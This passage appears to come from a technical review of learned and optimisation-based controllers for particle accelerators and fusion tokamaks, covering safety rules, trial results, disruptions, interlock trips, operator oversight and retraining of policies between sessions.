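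The policy came closer to the target than Bayesian optimisation in 96% of 300 simulated tasks and in 13 of 22 tasks on the real accelerator. If the two methods were equally good, the policy would win at least 13 of 22 about a quarter of the time, so that count alone is weak evidence. The size of the errors is stronger evidence, because the policy's typical error was 24 micrometres, about half that of Bayesian optimisation and close to the screen's accuracy of 20 micrometres. The policy also converged faster.

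The team aligned the beam before each day's measurements, mainly to help Bayesian optimisation, which performs poorly if the beam is off the screen at the start. They estimated from simulations that without this alignment, errors would have been 5–33% higher for the policy and 12–121% higher for Bayesian optimisation. However, Bayesian optimisation improves a lot if it starts with measurements from a similar task, and it takes much less work to set up, so it remains a sensible choice for a task that a laboratory does only a few times.

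The two methods also look different to someone watching. The policy usually adjusts the magnets smoothly towards the target and then stays there. Bayesian optimisation keeps trying other settings even after it has found a good one, so an operator can't easily tell a deliberate trial from a failure. Its abrupt changes can also do harm. At ARES, erratic commands sometimes caused glitches in the magnets' power supplies.

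Neither method left the beam worse than it was at the start. This is only limited reassurance, because every run began from the same rough magnet settings and not from a beam that an operator had already tuned. An earlier version of the study, *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023), describes a rare failure in which the policy's commands oscillated and the beam swung back and forth around its target. Policies from separate training runs did the same, and the team did not know why.

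### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation discovers that a setting causes beam loss by trying it. Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a rule about which settings the program may try. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested a version of it on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. It works as follows:

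1. The program starts from a setting that people know to be safe, and measures the beam's quality and losses there.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For each untried setting x, the model gives a predicted loss μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), expressed as a standard deviation. The uncertainty is larger far from the settings already measured.
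3. The program excludes every setting that does not satisfy the safety rule below.
4. Among the remaining settings, it usually picks the one that could plausibly give the best beam. If a better beam might lie outside the permitted region, it may instead pick a setting at the edge, where a measurement could extend the region.
5. The machine moves to the new setting and settles, and the program measures again and updates the model.

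The safety rule is

μ(x) + k·σ(x) + m ≤ L

where L is the loss limit, k is the number of standard deviations to allow for, and m is an optional extra margin. Suppose the limit is 6, the predicted loss is 4, k is 2 and there is no extra margin. With an uncertainty of 1, the sum is 4 + 2 = 6, so the program may just try the setting. With an uncertainty of 1.5, the sum is 7 and the program must refuse it, even though the predicted loss is the same. It may become permissible later, once measurements nearby have reduced the uncertainty.

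The rule limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a setting that just passes at two standard deviations has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. If a run included 50 such settings with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be about two in three. Most settings in a real run are further from the limit, so the actual risk is lower.

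Kirschner and colleagues used one standard deviation and, in their later configuration, an extra margin of 10% of the limit. In the example, this still allows an uncertainty of 1 and refuses 1.5, but it would also allow 1.4, where the chance of exceeding the limit is nearly 8%.

### The trials at SwissFEL and HIPA

SwissFEL produces X-ray pulses by sending electrons through undulators, long rows of permanent magnets. Stray electrons can gradually demagnetise the magnets, so operators want to keep electron losses low while maximising X-ray output. The program adjusted the target positions that a feedback system used to steer the beam through the undulators. Kirschner and colleagues give the number of positions as ten in one place and 24 in another. The program combined the readings of 16 loss monitors into a single constraint.

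The team compared safe Bayesian optimisation, with and without a limit on the size of each step, with CMA-ES, a search method that has no safety rule. All three reached a similar X-ray output. Without the step limit, the output often dropped during the search, which would disturb an experiment using the X-rays. The trial is therefore good evidence for limiting steps. It provides little evidence about the safety rule, because the team observed no losses and the rule had almost nothing to prevent.

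The other accelerator, HIPA, is a harder test because it produces an intense proton beam and any of 224 signals could come close enough to its limit to matter. In a low-intensity test with five magnets, Nelder–Mead triggered an interlock at step 12 and Bayesian optimisation without the safety rule triggered one at step 19. The safe versions finished without a trip. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock limit, the program used the warning level as the limit, which left some room for mistakes.

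At full intensity, with 16 magnets, CMA-ES tripped the machine after 50 steps. One safe version tripped it after 110 steps, and another completed the task twice. This experiment used an earlier configuration with no extra margin, so a setting could pass with a 16% chance of exceeding the limit even if the model was right.

The model may also have been wrong. To save computing time, the team had replaced the 224 constraints with a single constraint on the highest signal. As the magnet settings change, the highest reading can switch from one monitor to another, which puts a kink in a curve that the model assumes is smooth. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the kink made the uncertainty estimates unreliable, although noise in a signal close to its limit could also have caused the trip.

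The model's most important assumption is how quickly losses can change with the settings. If the assumed rate is too low, one good measurement makes a wide range of settings look safe, including some that aren't. A rate set too high makes the program very cautious and slow. After a bad step, the model may predict no safe setting within reach, and the user has to go back to an earlier one. The machine can also drift, so a setting that was safe an hour ago may no longer be safe.

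The team tried to make these assumptions visible. During the search, the program plotted its measurements, predictions and uncertainty, with the supposedly safe range in green and the unsafe range in red. An expert who knew that a magnet was sensitive could see that the green range was too wide and choose more cautious parameters. The plot is more useful than watching the beam alone because it lets a person object before the program tries a dangerous setting.

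### Unattended tuning at the Proton Synchrotron

Particles in the PS travel in bunches. To prepare a beam for the LHC, the ring splits each incoming bunch into three and then splits each of those into four. The first split depends on three radio-frequency fields whose timing and strength must match, or the new bunches come out uneven. Conventional optimisers had been too slow at matching these fields.

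Wulff and Lasheen combined three networks trained in simulation. The first estimates the timing error from how the bunch changes shape. Two reinforcement-learning policies then make finer corrections. One adjusts the timing by up to 10 degrees of phase per step, and the other adjusts the strength of the middle field by up to 2%. Neither the estimator nor the policies worked reliably alone.

The unattended controller checks the beam after each cycle. If the bunches are even enough, it does nothing. Otherwise it corrects the timing first, then the strength. Wulff and Lasheen replaced the original quality measure with one based directly on the bunches' lengths and intensities, partly because it was easier to interpret. They also found that the policy for correcting strength sometimes settled on a poor value, so they retrained it without the bunch lengths, which they suspected were causing the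 problem.

In a stress test, the team changed the beam's intensity and introduced errors in timing and strength. Each time, the controller restored the beam within a few steps, without manual corrections to the settings. Over three months on the main LHC beam, it usually needed fewer than ten steps and often only one.

This is the strongest evidence here for unattended tuning because it comes from normal operation. But the finding that bunches were even when controller error was low partly follows from how the error is calculated, which uses bunch lengths and intensities. Comparing similar periods with the controller on and off would better measure its benefit.

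### Routine use in 2026

CERN has gone further than most laboratories in adopting automated tuning. Its teams share a software framework for optimisation, and *Geoff* (2025) reports that it is used throughout the accelerator complex. In the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), a form of Bayesian optimisation that allows for change over time counteracts ripple from the electricity grid. Kain reports that it raised ion transmission by more than 15% and now runs whenever the ring accelerates ions.

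Remta, Velotti and Rezagholi (2026) used a learned policy to keep the timing of injection kickers matched to the beam as the machine drifted. The policy was slightly less accurate than a conventional numerical optimiser but reached its answer much faster.

CERN's management approved the Efficient Particle Accelerators project in autumn 2023. Kain's *The Efficient Particle Accelerators project at CERN* describes nine work packages, which cover much more than beam tuning, including scheduling, filling the LHC and recovering from faults. Staff sometimes change the beam schedule by hand 20 to 40 times a day, according to CERN's *How can physicists make particle accelerators more efficient?* Each change takes around five minutes, so the daily total is about 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. Cotte (2024) describes a plan to test prototypes in operation until the LHC's next long shutdown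 and to continue the project until that shutdown ends.

One of the prototypes restarts a kicker magnet in the PS after minor faults. Ellison, Velotti and Algelly, in *Automation in Accelerator Beam Transfer*, report fifteen successful recoveries since 23 May 2026. Each time, the prototype alerts experts and adds a logbook entry with a snapshot of the machine's data. In the first week, these records showed a recurring fault, and an expert changed the settings to make it less frequent.

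In a second project, a neural network classifies events that trip a safety interlock on an injection kicker in the SPS. The magnet sometimes sparks, and staff must then recondition it at high voltage before using it again, but harmless pressure spikes can trip the same interlock. The network distinguishes the two with close to 100% accuracy on recordings from 2023, and the team plans to connect it to the program that reconditions the magnet. The interlock would still stop the magnet, but a wrong classification could return it to service without the conditioning it needs. Recent faults would be a better test than the 2023 recordings, because EXL-50U's disruption predictor did much worse on later discharges.

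The same group built and deployed an automatic re-arm system for the SPS beam dump in one day. That is very quick for software that returns protection equipment to service, and it seems acceptable only if separate interlocks confirm that the dump is ready. Ellison and colleagues say that experts must remain in control of recovery at all times.

Progress at other facilities is uneven. *Automation strategy and status at European XFEL* (Scholz, 2026) describes automated scanning and tuning at the X-ray laser near Hamburg, intended partly to reduce the need for experts in unusual operating modes. A University of Liverpool workshop programme (2026) lists a two-week test of reinforcement learning on one of HIPA's cyclotrons, but this work is still a feasibility study.

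*Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community*, by Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, reports 29 assessments of accelerators, collected in September 2025 using a scale from 0 to 5. About a third were at level 1, where software assists operators but does not automate their work. At level 2 (31%), operators can start automatic tuning routines, and at level 3 (also 31%), feedback maintains the beam under stable conditions. Only the LHC was at level 4, where people mainly start and supervise automatic procedures, and no accelerator was at level 5, where routine use needs no operator. The scale is rough, since people who independently rated the same accelerator differed by one level in four of six comparisons.

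When asked what would drive the next step, 62% of respondents named automatic tuning algorithms and 45% named sequencers, which run fixed procedures. Far fewer named neural networks, and hardly any named language models. A few machines routinely use learned policies, but most accelerator automation still consists of simpler programs.

### What an operator could notice in time

Having an operator watch the tuning works best for errors that develop over several steps. An operator at ARES could recognise oscillating magnets or a beam that had left the screen, and stop the program before much time was lost. At COSY, the operator has six seconds between steps, which is enough to notice one bad change and perhaps prevent the next, if the operator is paying attention and is allowed to stop the run before knowing what went wrong.

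An operator cannot react in time to a single bad step. At HIPA, the interlock stopped the beam before the program had recorded the loss that caused the trip. A person could have prevented the trip only by checking the plot of predicted losses or a list of proposed changes and rejecting the setting beforehand.

Other errors may not appear on the display the operator is watching. *Autonomous Control of a Particle Accelerator using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pang, Thulasidasan and Rybarcyk, 2020) reports simulations of a Los Alamos accelerator in which the best setting for one stage could produce a bad beam in the next. An operator watching only the first stage would see an improvement. Slow damage, such as the demagnetisation of SwissFEL's undulators, is also hard to notice from step to step.

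Restoring the old settings usually helps but doesn't bring back exactly the same beam. Magnets with iron cores have hysteresis, so their field depends on past currents as well as the present one. When the ARES team returned to the best settings that Bayesian optimisation found, the beam error differed from its earlier value by a median of 11 micrometres and at most 42. That was tolerable at ARES, but a more sensitive machine might need a standard magnet cycle or some retuning after a failed run.

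It is hard to judge from the published records how much operators contributed. Kirschner and colleagues report which methods tripped HIPA and at which step, and Kaiser and colleagues report how well restored settings worked. Awal and colleagues report accuracy, time and transmission, but not whether anyone intervened at COSY or restored the magnets. A policy that needed an operator to intervene twice could therefore have the same published result as one that needed no help. Recording the settings before each run, and every manual stop with its reason, would take little effort and would show whether a supervised program was ready to run unattended.

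## Failures when the machine differs from the training model

A mismatch between the training model and the real machine, called the simulator-to-machine gap, may slightly reduce a learned controller's accuracy or may cause it to lose the beam or plasma altogether. Laboratories mostly discover a simulator's errors on the real machine, because more testing in the same simulator can't reveal them.

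### Sources of the gap

The training model may get the physics wrong. Choi and colleagues tested this in their simulated ITER-sized tokamak, where a frozen policy controlled the plasma's stored energy and its safety factor, a measure of the magnetic field's twist, which matters for stability. With the physics used in training, the typical relative error was 3.2%. They then changed the model of heat transport, the density, the conditions at the plasma's edge and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. The error was 5.3% under one alternative and 4.3% under another, though the targets differed between tests. These increases are small, but the team chose both alternatives, and a real plasma could differ in a way that neither covers.

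A model can also fit past data very well and still be wrong in a new situation. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on Injector 2, the cyclotron that feeds HIPA's main ring. A model of the machine, fitted to about 27 million samples, explained 99% of the variation in data not used in the fitting. In one configuration, a policy trained first on this model learned faster on the real cyclotron. In another, with only two of the four accelerating resonators running, the same kind of pre-training made learning slower and less stable than training from scratch.

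Live measurements tend to be noisier than training data, and hardware may be missing or faulty. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in an experiment on DIII-D, reported in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*. The gyrotrons and particle beams did not always respond properly during their session, which they describe as common on a tokamak.

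The training data may omit a phase of operation. Sonker and colleagues trained only on the flat-top, the steady middle part of a discharge, and gave their policy control only after that part had begun. Limiting a policy's control to the phases it was trained on is an easy precaution. The policy on EXL-50U performed worse when its control window extended into the ramp-down.

Finally, the reward may leave out or undervalue something that operators care about, as when COSY's early reward left out lost beam. Choi and colleagues' simulation is a subtler case. Their reward multiplies a score for stored energy by a score for the safety factor. The energy score falls to 0.1 at an error of 200 megajoules, and the safety factor score falls to 0.1 at an error of 2.0. If the targets are 400 megajoules and 3, a 5% error in energy is 20 megajoules, or 10% of 200, while a 5% error in the safety factor is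 0.15, or 7.5% of 2.0. The same percentage error therefore lowers the reward more when it is in energy. When the plasma current and beam power reached their upper limits, the policy usually kept the energy near its target but not the safety factor. An operator worried about stability might have preferred the opposite, but the priority given to energy was only implicit in the two scaling constants.

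### Tearing avoidance on DIII-D

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe the policy mentioned earlier that used beam power and plasma shape to avoid tearing modes. They first trained a network on past DIII-D discharges to predict the plasma's pressure and "tearability", the likelihood of a tearing mode on a scale from 0 to 1, 25 milliseconds ahead. They then trained the policy using this network as the simulator.

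The policy received five profiles of the plasma, including its density, temperature and rotation. It set the total beam power and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half, a measure of how D-shaped the cross-section is. Conventional software converted these values into commands for eight beams and the shaping coils. The team kept the safety factor and the beams' torque low so that the discharges would resemble ITER's planned baseline scenario, in which tearing modes often end the discharge.

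The reward depended on the normalised pressure β_N, the predicted tearability T and a threshold k:

R = β_N, if T < k

R = k − T, otherwise

With the threshold k at 0.5 and a pressure of 2, a tearability of 0.49 earns a reward of 2, while 0.51 earns −0.01. This sudden drop makes staying below the threshold more important than gaining pressure. Below the threshold, however, the reward doesn't depend on tearability, so at the same pressure 0.49 earns as much as 0.1. Training therefore favours raising the pressure until the estimated risk is just under k, and whoever chooses k decides how much risk the controller will take.

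Seo and colleagues trained versions with three thresholds and compared them with conventional control.

| Discharge | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, k = 0.2 | Tearing mode at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, k = 0.5 | No disruptive instability before the planned end of the flat-top |
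| 193281 | Policy, k = 0.7 | Same, but estimated risk stayed around 0.7 after 3.5 s |
| 193282 | Policy, with added microwave heating | Disruption after the plasma current fell |

Only the most cautious version of the policy failed to avoid a tearing mode. In discharge 193277, it kept the estimated risk below 0.2 until 5 seconds. The prediction network forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy requested less beam power, the response it relied on, but the power was already at its minimum. The team had set this minimum to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state and had not included it in training.

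Because the cautious version kept requesting less power, it often sat at the minimum, where it could not reduce power further. An operator or a simple program could watch for a command that stays at its limit, and either relax the limit or return control before an instability appears. It would be better to train the policy with the same limits that the machine will enforce.

The comparison discharges show that the policy could sustain a plasma in conditions where a fixed pressure target of 2.3 had led to a disruption. Its discharge with k at 0.5 also achieved more pressure over time than the conventional discharge with a target of 1.7. The discharges do not show whether a fixed target of 2.0 would have done as well. They also do not establish that 0.5 is a better threshold than 0.2, since the comparison included only one discharge at each threshold.

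Seo and colleagues also report that all but one of the session's earlier discharges disrupted, compared with only two once the policy was in use. The earlier group includes discharges in which a tearing mode appeared before the policy could take control, which weakens the comparison. The risk estimates during the successful discharges came from the same network used to train the policy, so the independent evidence of success is that no disruptive tearing mode appeared. A 10% error in measured density also changes these estimates by about 20% on average, enough to raise one from 0.45 to 0.54 and cross the middle threshold.

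Discharge 193282 disrupted after a sudden loss of control over the plasma current. Seo and colleagues consider this loss not directly related to the policy, which is plausible because the policy did not control the current. While the policy was active, the estimated risk briefly passed the threshold and then fell again, but the plasma eventually disrupted because its current was too low.

### Better in simulation, worse on TCV

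After the first experiments on TCV, Tracey and colleagues worked on three practical problems: rewards that did not produce accurate control, small persistent errors, and slow training.

The original reward gave full marks to any shape error below half a centimetre, so training did little to reduce smaller errors. A stricter reward, with full marks only for a perfect shape, cut the average simulated error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres on a simple task. It backfired on a harder task, in which the policy had to create a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points close together. Early attempts scored so badly that the reward gave almost no indication of how to improve. Training with the lenient reward first and the strict one afterwards solved this and reduced the simulated error in the X-points' positions by 57%.

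The team then tested three policies for the simple task on the real tokamak.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| From the earlier work | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Trained with updated software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was close to the edge of the range covered in training, and that the most finely tuned policy performed less well under those conditions. The error started low and grew during the discharge, which fits their explanation. Each policy was tested in only one discharge, so the ranking could be due to chance. Even so, a laboratory that approved the policy with the best simulation score would have chosen one that did worse on the machine.

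The snowflake policy had a more serious failure. In shot 77505 it formed the two X-points 34 centimetres apart and brought them to within 6.7 centimetres of each other, as planned. Before it lost control, its typical position error was 1.74 centimetres, about half that of the earlier snowflake experiment but more than six times the simulated value. Vertical oscillations then grew, the plasma's boundary switched back and forth between the X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover.

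The small lasting errors arose because the original policy responded only to the latest measurements, so it could not correct for the plasma current having been slightly off for a long time. The team added the average error so far to the policy's inputs, which acts roughly like the integral term in PID control. In simulation, this removed much of the lasting error in the current but slightly increased the errors in shape.

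Training was slow because the simulator needed about two seconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step, or more than five hours for a one-second discharge. The team divided the discharge into three parts and trained the policy on them in parallel as well as in sequence, which cut training for one task from about 40 hours to 10. A real discharge showed no ill effects from the faster training. Training time limits how quickly a laboratory can correct a policy after a failure reveals a wrong assumption.

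Operators can also take a policy outside its training conditions by changing the target. In simulation, moving the target shape down by 2 centimetres without further training raised the policy's shape error only from 0.67 to 0.78 centimetres. A shift of 10 centimetres raised it to 3.4 centimetres, and after a shift of 20 centimetres the policy could no longer form the X-point. Approval of a policy should therefore specify the range of targets as well as the machine.

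### Profile control learned from old discharges

The temperature and rotation of a plasma vary from its centre to its edge, and physics simulators don't predict these profiles reliably enough to train a controller. Sonker and colleagues instead trained networks on roughly 18,000 past DIII-D discharges to model the plasma, then trained their policy on that model. The follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (November 2026), used about 16,000. The data cover more than a decade, in which the laboratory changed the wall, sensors and actuators, so some of the discharges came from a machine configured differently from the current one.

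A bigger problem was that the plasma model learned from smooth profiles, which software can reconstruct after a discharge, while the controller receives faster, noisier estimates during one. Both teams tried and failed to train a model directly on the noisy estimates. In the first experiment, Sonker and colleagues added random noise during training, but on the real machine the rotation stayed offset from its target. It also jumped near the centre of the plasma for no clear reason, then returned without any action by the controller, so even the experiment's apparent successes need careful interpretation.

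The November 2026 team added a correction step, a second network called the converter that turns a smooth profile into an imitation of a live one. They trained it on about 5,000 discharges for which they had both kinds of profile. During its own training, the policy received the converted profiles, while the plasma model and the reward continued to use the smooth ones.

The score is a sum of penalties for tracking errors, lasting errors and changes in pressure, so it is negative, and closer to zero is better. For rotation, the score was about −299 on smooth measurements. On live-style measurements, a policy trained without the converter scored −1032, and one trained with it scored −405. Noise thus more than tripled the penalty, and training with the converter avoided roughly 85% of the increase. For temperature, the converter improved the score from −353 to −247.

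This test is biased in the converter's favour because its live-style measurements came from the same network that had prepared the policy. Repeating it with a different plasma model gave a similar benefit, but that doesn't test the converter itself. A better check used recorded live measurements. The policy's commands for these correlated closely (0.97) with its commands for converted profiles, and for rotation 83% of the commands fell within the range the team expected from the converter. However, a recording can't show how the plasma would have responded to the new commands.

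The team had time for only two real discharges. Both used the converter-trained policy, so they can't show whether the converter helped. In the rotation test, the typical error was 27 kilometres per second against an average target of 139, a normalised error of 0.196. For temperature, the normalised error was 0.518, or about half the target. The temperature averaged 0.56 kiloelectronvolts above its target, and this offset accounts for about 60% of the mean squared error. The main problem was that the controller did not lower the temperature enough, possibly because its actuators could not do so in time. The team calls both discharges demonstrations, which seems right.

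In the rotation test, the policy also disturbed the plasma by responding to a reading that was probably false. At the start of the policy's window, the measured rotation rose sharply, which the team attributes largely to diagnostic errors. The policy cut the power of some of the beams, and the rotation fell below its target. The policy then used microwave heating to bring it back up, which took most of a second.

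A constant error, like the offset that Choi and colleagues added to the energy reading, would be harder to notice than a spike. With an offset of 50 megajoules, their policy settled at a true energy of about 223 megajoules when the target was 270. A filter that rejects sudden jumps might have caught the spike on DIII-D, but it would not correct a constant offset. It could also discard a real change.

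Neither experiment shows how a policy responds if a sensor or actuator drops out. The November 2026 team says such dropouts are common in real tests but were missing from its training simulations. A policy that requests more power from a beam that has stopped might keep raising the request or use another actuator instead. Finding out which would require a test, preferably in a simulator first.

### The record of harmful incidents

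As of December 2026, there seems to be no published report of a learned controller damaging an accelerator or fusion machine, though an obscure or unpublished case would be easy to miss. There are reports of disruptions and interlock trips while learning programs were in control.

| Machine | What happened | Explanation given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, shot 77505 | Disruption | Vertical oscillations grew under the policy | Tracey and colleagues |
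| DIII-D, 193277 | Disruption | Beam power was already at a minimum that training had left out | Seo and colleagues |
| DIII-D, 193282 | Disruption | Loss of plasma current, considered unrelated to the policy | Seo and colleagues |
| Injector 2, 2025 | 88 interlocks in five training runs | Mostly trial and error before the policy settled | Haj Tahar and colleagues |
| HIPA, full intensity | One trip during safe Bayesian optimisation | Unreliable uncertainty estimates or a noisy signal | Kirschner and colleagues |

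The Injector 2 team trained the policy on the real cyclotron, but at 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the current at which operators had set up the machine. They also added their own interlocks, which returned the machine to its last valid setting or, if that failed, suspended learned control until the beam had been stable for 40 seconds. Some of the 88 events probably came from these added interlocks rather than the machine's own protection. Only seven occurred after a policy had settled.

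Operators retuning Injector 2 by hand between configurations also triggered interlocks: three, three, seven and none in four sessions of 9 to 47 minutes. They worked partly at much higher current, so these rates can't be compared with those under learned control, but an interlock during learned control isn't necessarily a failure of the program.

The absence of reported damage is weak evidence of safety, partly because there have been few trials. Suppose learned controllers had run in 100 tokamak discharges without causing damage. Even if the true risk were 3% per discharge, which would be unacceptable on an expensive machine, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no damage (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The controllers also ran only briefly in each discharge. At two seconds each, 100 runs would total 200 seconds, less than the 300 seconds for which ITER is meant to sustain a single high-power plasma.

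Learned controllers have longer records on accelerators. Wulff and Lasheen, for example, describe three months of unattended tuning at CERN's Proton Synchrotron. But the most likely mistake there is a set of uneven bunches, so months without damage are weak evidence of how a controller would behave where mistakes are dangerous.

Selective publication distorts the record further, because researchers have more reason to write up a trial that worked than one that ended in a disruption on the first attempt. A company may not want to publish either kind of trial. Failures are also hard to attribute. On a tokamak where a third of discharges disrupt anyway, one more would hardly stand out, and gradual damage might never be traced to the program that contributed to it.

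These controllers ran on top of clamps, interlocks and conventional software, often at low beam current or on fairly small tokamaks. The lack of damage is a result of all these conditions together, so it supports repeating a trial under the same protection, but not reducing that protection.

For larger machines, the disruptions are more informative than the lack of damage. TCV and DIII-D can usually survive a disruption and run again, but Seo and colleagues warn that even a few could irreversibly damage ITER's plasma-facing components. A policy that loses one plasma in twenty might be useful for research on TCV, but it would use up ITER's entire allowance for disruptions at full current.

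## Controllers that change after approval

A laboratory that finds a gap between its simulator and its machine will usually want to retrain the controller. The retrained controller is a different program from the one people tested. Researchers use "adaptive" for four arrangements, which offer very different opportunities to check the program before it acts.

### Four meanings of "adaptive"

| Arrangement | Example | What people can test before use | What could have changed since |
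|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that responds to its measurements | Magnet tuning at COSY | The exact policy that will run | The machine, its sensors and the targets |
| Model replaced between sessions | New shape-control policies on DIII-D | The new model, if staff repeat the tests | The whole model, including how it reads its inputs |
| Model retrained between run days | Ramp-down design on TCV | The new model and its plans, in the time available | The data behind the model, and often the plan itself |
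| Policy that learns while it has command | Oscillation damping at KARA | The starting policy, the learning method and the limits | The policy's parameters, perhaps every few seconds |

A frozen policy can look adaptive because it responds to whatever it measures. Anzalone describes a simulation of an LHC feedback system that uses 16 magnets to correct the frequency at which the beam oscillates around its path. When one magnet stuck at a random setting, the conventional controller failed in every test, while one learned policy succeeded in a third of them without any change to its parameters.

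Even after a policy is frozen, the machine it controls can change. *Automatic setup of 18 MeV electron beamline using machine learning* (2022) reports that a trained policy could set up a beamline at CERN in a handful of steps, where numerical optimisers might need a few hundred. The policy works only if the beam still responds as it did in training, but unmeasured conditions made the response vary over time.

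Anzalone also describes work for CERN's AWAKE beamline in which the policy itself changes, adapting within three to six steps. The work uses meta-learning, which trains a policy so that a little new data is enough to retrain it. An operator watching the beam could hardly tell this adaptation from a frozen policy's ordinary corrections, so the control system has to record whether the parameters changed.

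### Learning on the accelerator at KARA

Electrons in a storage ring swing from side to side around their intended path, and a sudden push makes the swing larger. In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) trained small policies to damp this motion at KARA, the ring in Karlsruhe. The beam there swings about 700,000 times a second, so the team ran the policy on dedicated hardware that turns a measurement into a kick in 2.8 microseconds. The network took the beam's last eight positions as input, and the best version had only 12 neurons between its inputs and output.

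In each attempt, the policy controlled the beam for 2,048 turns of the ring, or 784 microseconds. Early in the attempt, the injection magnets knocked the beam off its path. The hardware added random noise to the policy's kicks so that the policy would try different actions, and recorded the beam positions and kicks. A computer in the control room then fetched the record, calculated the reward, updated the network and loaded the new parameters onto the hardware. The best version used a reward of −x², where x is the beam's distance from its intended path.

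The policy therefore changed only between attempts. A hundred updates took 260 seconds, but the policy acted on the beam for less than 0.08 seconds of that time. The average interval of 2.6 seconds between updates would be long enough for another program to check each new set of parameters before loading it.

Training in a simple simulation took 137 seconds for the same number of updates, so training on the real ring did not save time. It did let the policy learn from the real beam. For example, the simulation left out a field that leaks from one of the injection magnets and shifts the beam, but a policy trained on the ring still damped the oscillation.

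KARA already had a commercial feedback system, which calculates each kick by multiplying recent positions by fixed coefficients and adding the results. The policies started from random parameters, yet after training every one damped the oscillation faster than this system, across three reward formulas and several network sizes. However, people usually tune such coefficients by hand, and the commercial system's performance varied with beam current, so more careful tuning for each current might have narrowed the difference.

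Scomparin and colleagues also repeated the training as the beam current fell by 20%, and the final policies earned almost the same reward. Each repeat produced a new policy, so the robustness they report is that of the training procedure over this range of currents. A laboratory that wanted to freeze one of these policies would still have to test it at other currents.

The reward stopped rising after about 50 updates, but a separate position monitor elsewhere in the ring showed that damping was still improving at around 100. Noise in the policy's own measurements had hidden the improvement, and could presumably hide a small deterioration too. An independent sensor is therefore useful for judging any controller that keeps learning.

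Two limits kept the possible harm small. The policy controlled a kicker orders of magnitude weaker than the injection magnets, and the team chose 2,048 turns so that a bad policy would not have time to lose the beam. These limits mattered because the untrained policy made the oscillation grow.

A feedback system in regular service has to run continuously, so the time limit would no longer apply. A bad update that made the oscillation grow by 10% in 784 microseconds would do little harm in one attempt. At that rate, the oscillation would become almost 200,000 times larger in a tenth of a second, and the ring would lose the beam long before then. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn safely in short bursts, but a laboratory would need longer tests, and probably an automatic cut-off, before leaving a learning policy switched on.

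### Following drift at a light source

The National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray source in New York State, needs its electron beam to stay on the same path as the machine drifts. Dong, Tian and Sun (2026), in *Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Orbit Feedback Control in NSLS-II Storage Ring*, propose a controller that would keep learning during normal operation. It reads 180 beam positions and sets 180 corrections. The simplest version of its model is

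s_(n+1) = s_n + R·a_n

where s_n is the list of position errors, a_n is the list of corrections, and the matrix R describes how each correction moves the beam at each monitor. As the ring runs, the program fits a new R to recent data and then retrains the policy on the updated model.

In simulations where R drifted, the adaptive controller kept its accuracy while the existing method got worse. On the real ring, the team knocked the beam off its path and let each controller bring it back. After one model update, the learned controller reduced the typical error to about 1 micrometre, compared with about 5 for the existing method. The team had no time for further updates and could not do a long run, so the claim that the controller can follow drift still rests on simulation.

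Continuous updating may also bias the training data. Dong and colleagues warn that this could happen with their method and make it generalise poorly. One likely reason is that a well-controlled beam rarely strays, so recent data contain few large corrections. If the policy always moves two magnets together, their separate effects can't be determined from the data. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting plenty of data before the first update, and suggest that future versions update only when performance falls.

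### Retraining between run days at TCV

The ramp-down trials on the TCV tokamak, described earlier as a possible default action, are also the most detailed example of retraining between run days. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 and published it in 2025. They built a model that combines physics with neural networks, so that it could learn from few examples. Its equation for the plasma's stored energy W is, in simplified form,

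dW/dt = P − W/τ

where P is the net heating power and τ is the time over which the plasma loses its energy. A formula with fitted coefficients estimates τ, and a network can then change the estimate by at most 25% in either direction. If the formula gives 20 milliseconds, the network can move it only to between 15 and 25. Retraining can also change the coefficients, so this isn't a complete limit, but it does stop the network from making wild corrections on its own.

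Only five of the past discharges available for training came from the high-pressure conditions the team wanted to study, and their ramp-downs were incomplete. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor. The team used these simulations and reinforcement learning to plan how the current, beam heating, height and width of the plasma should change. Retraining the model and designing new plans together took less than ten hours, so it was practical to do both between run days.

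| Discharges | Starting current | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81101 and 81102 | 140 kA | Existing plan disrupted at about 80 kA | Design a plan with the learned model |
| 81635 | 140 kA | Reached its targets, then disrupted, with poor control of position and shape | Retrain, and trace the control problem to old software |
| 81741 and 81745 | 140 kA | Used to fix the software | Retrain |
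| 81751 | 140 kA | Vertical displacement event | Add errors in the plasma's position to training |
| 81830 | 140 kA | Ended at low current and energy | Retrain |
| 82875 and 82876 | 140 kA | Ended below the target current | |
| 82877 and 82878 | 170 kA | Ended below the target current | |

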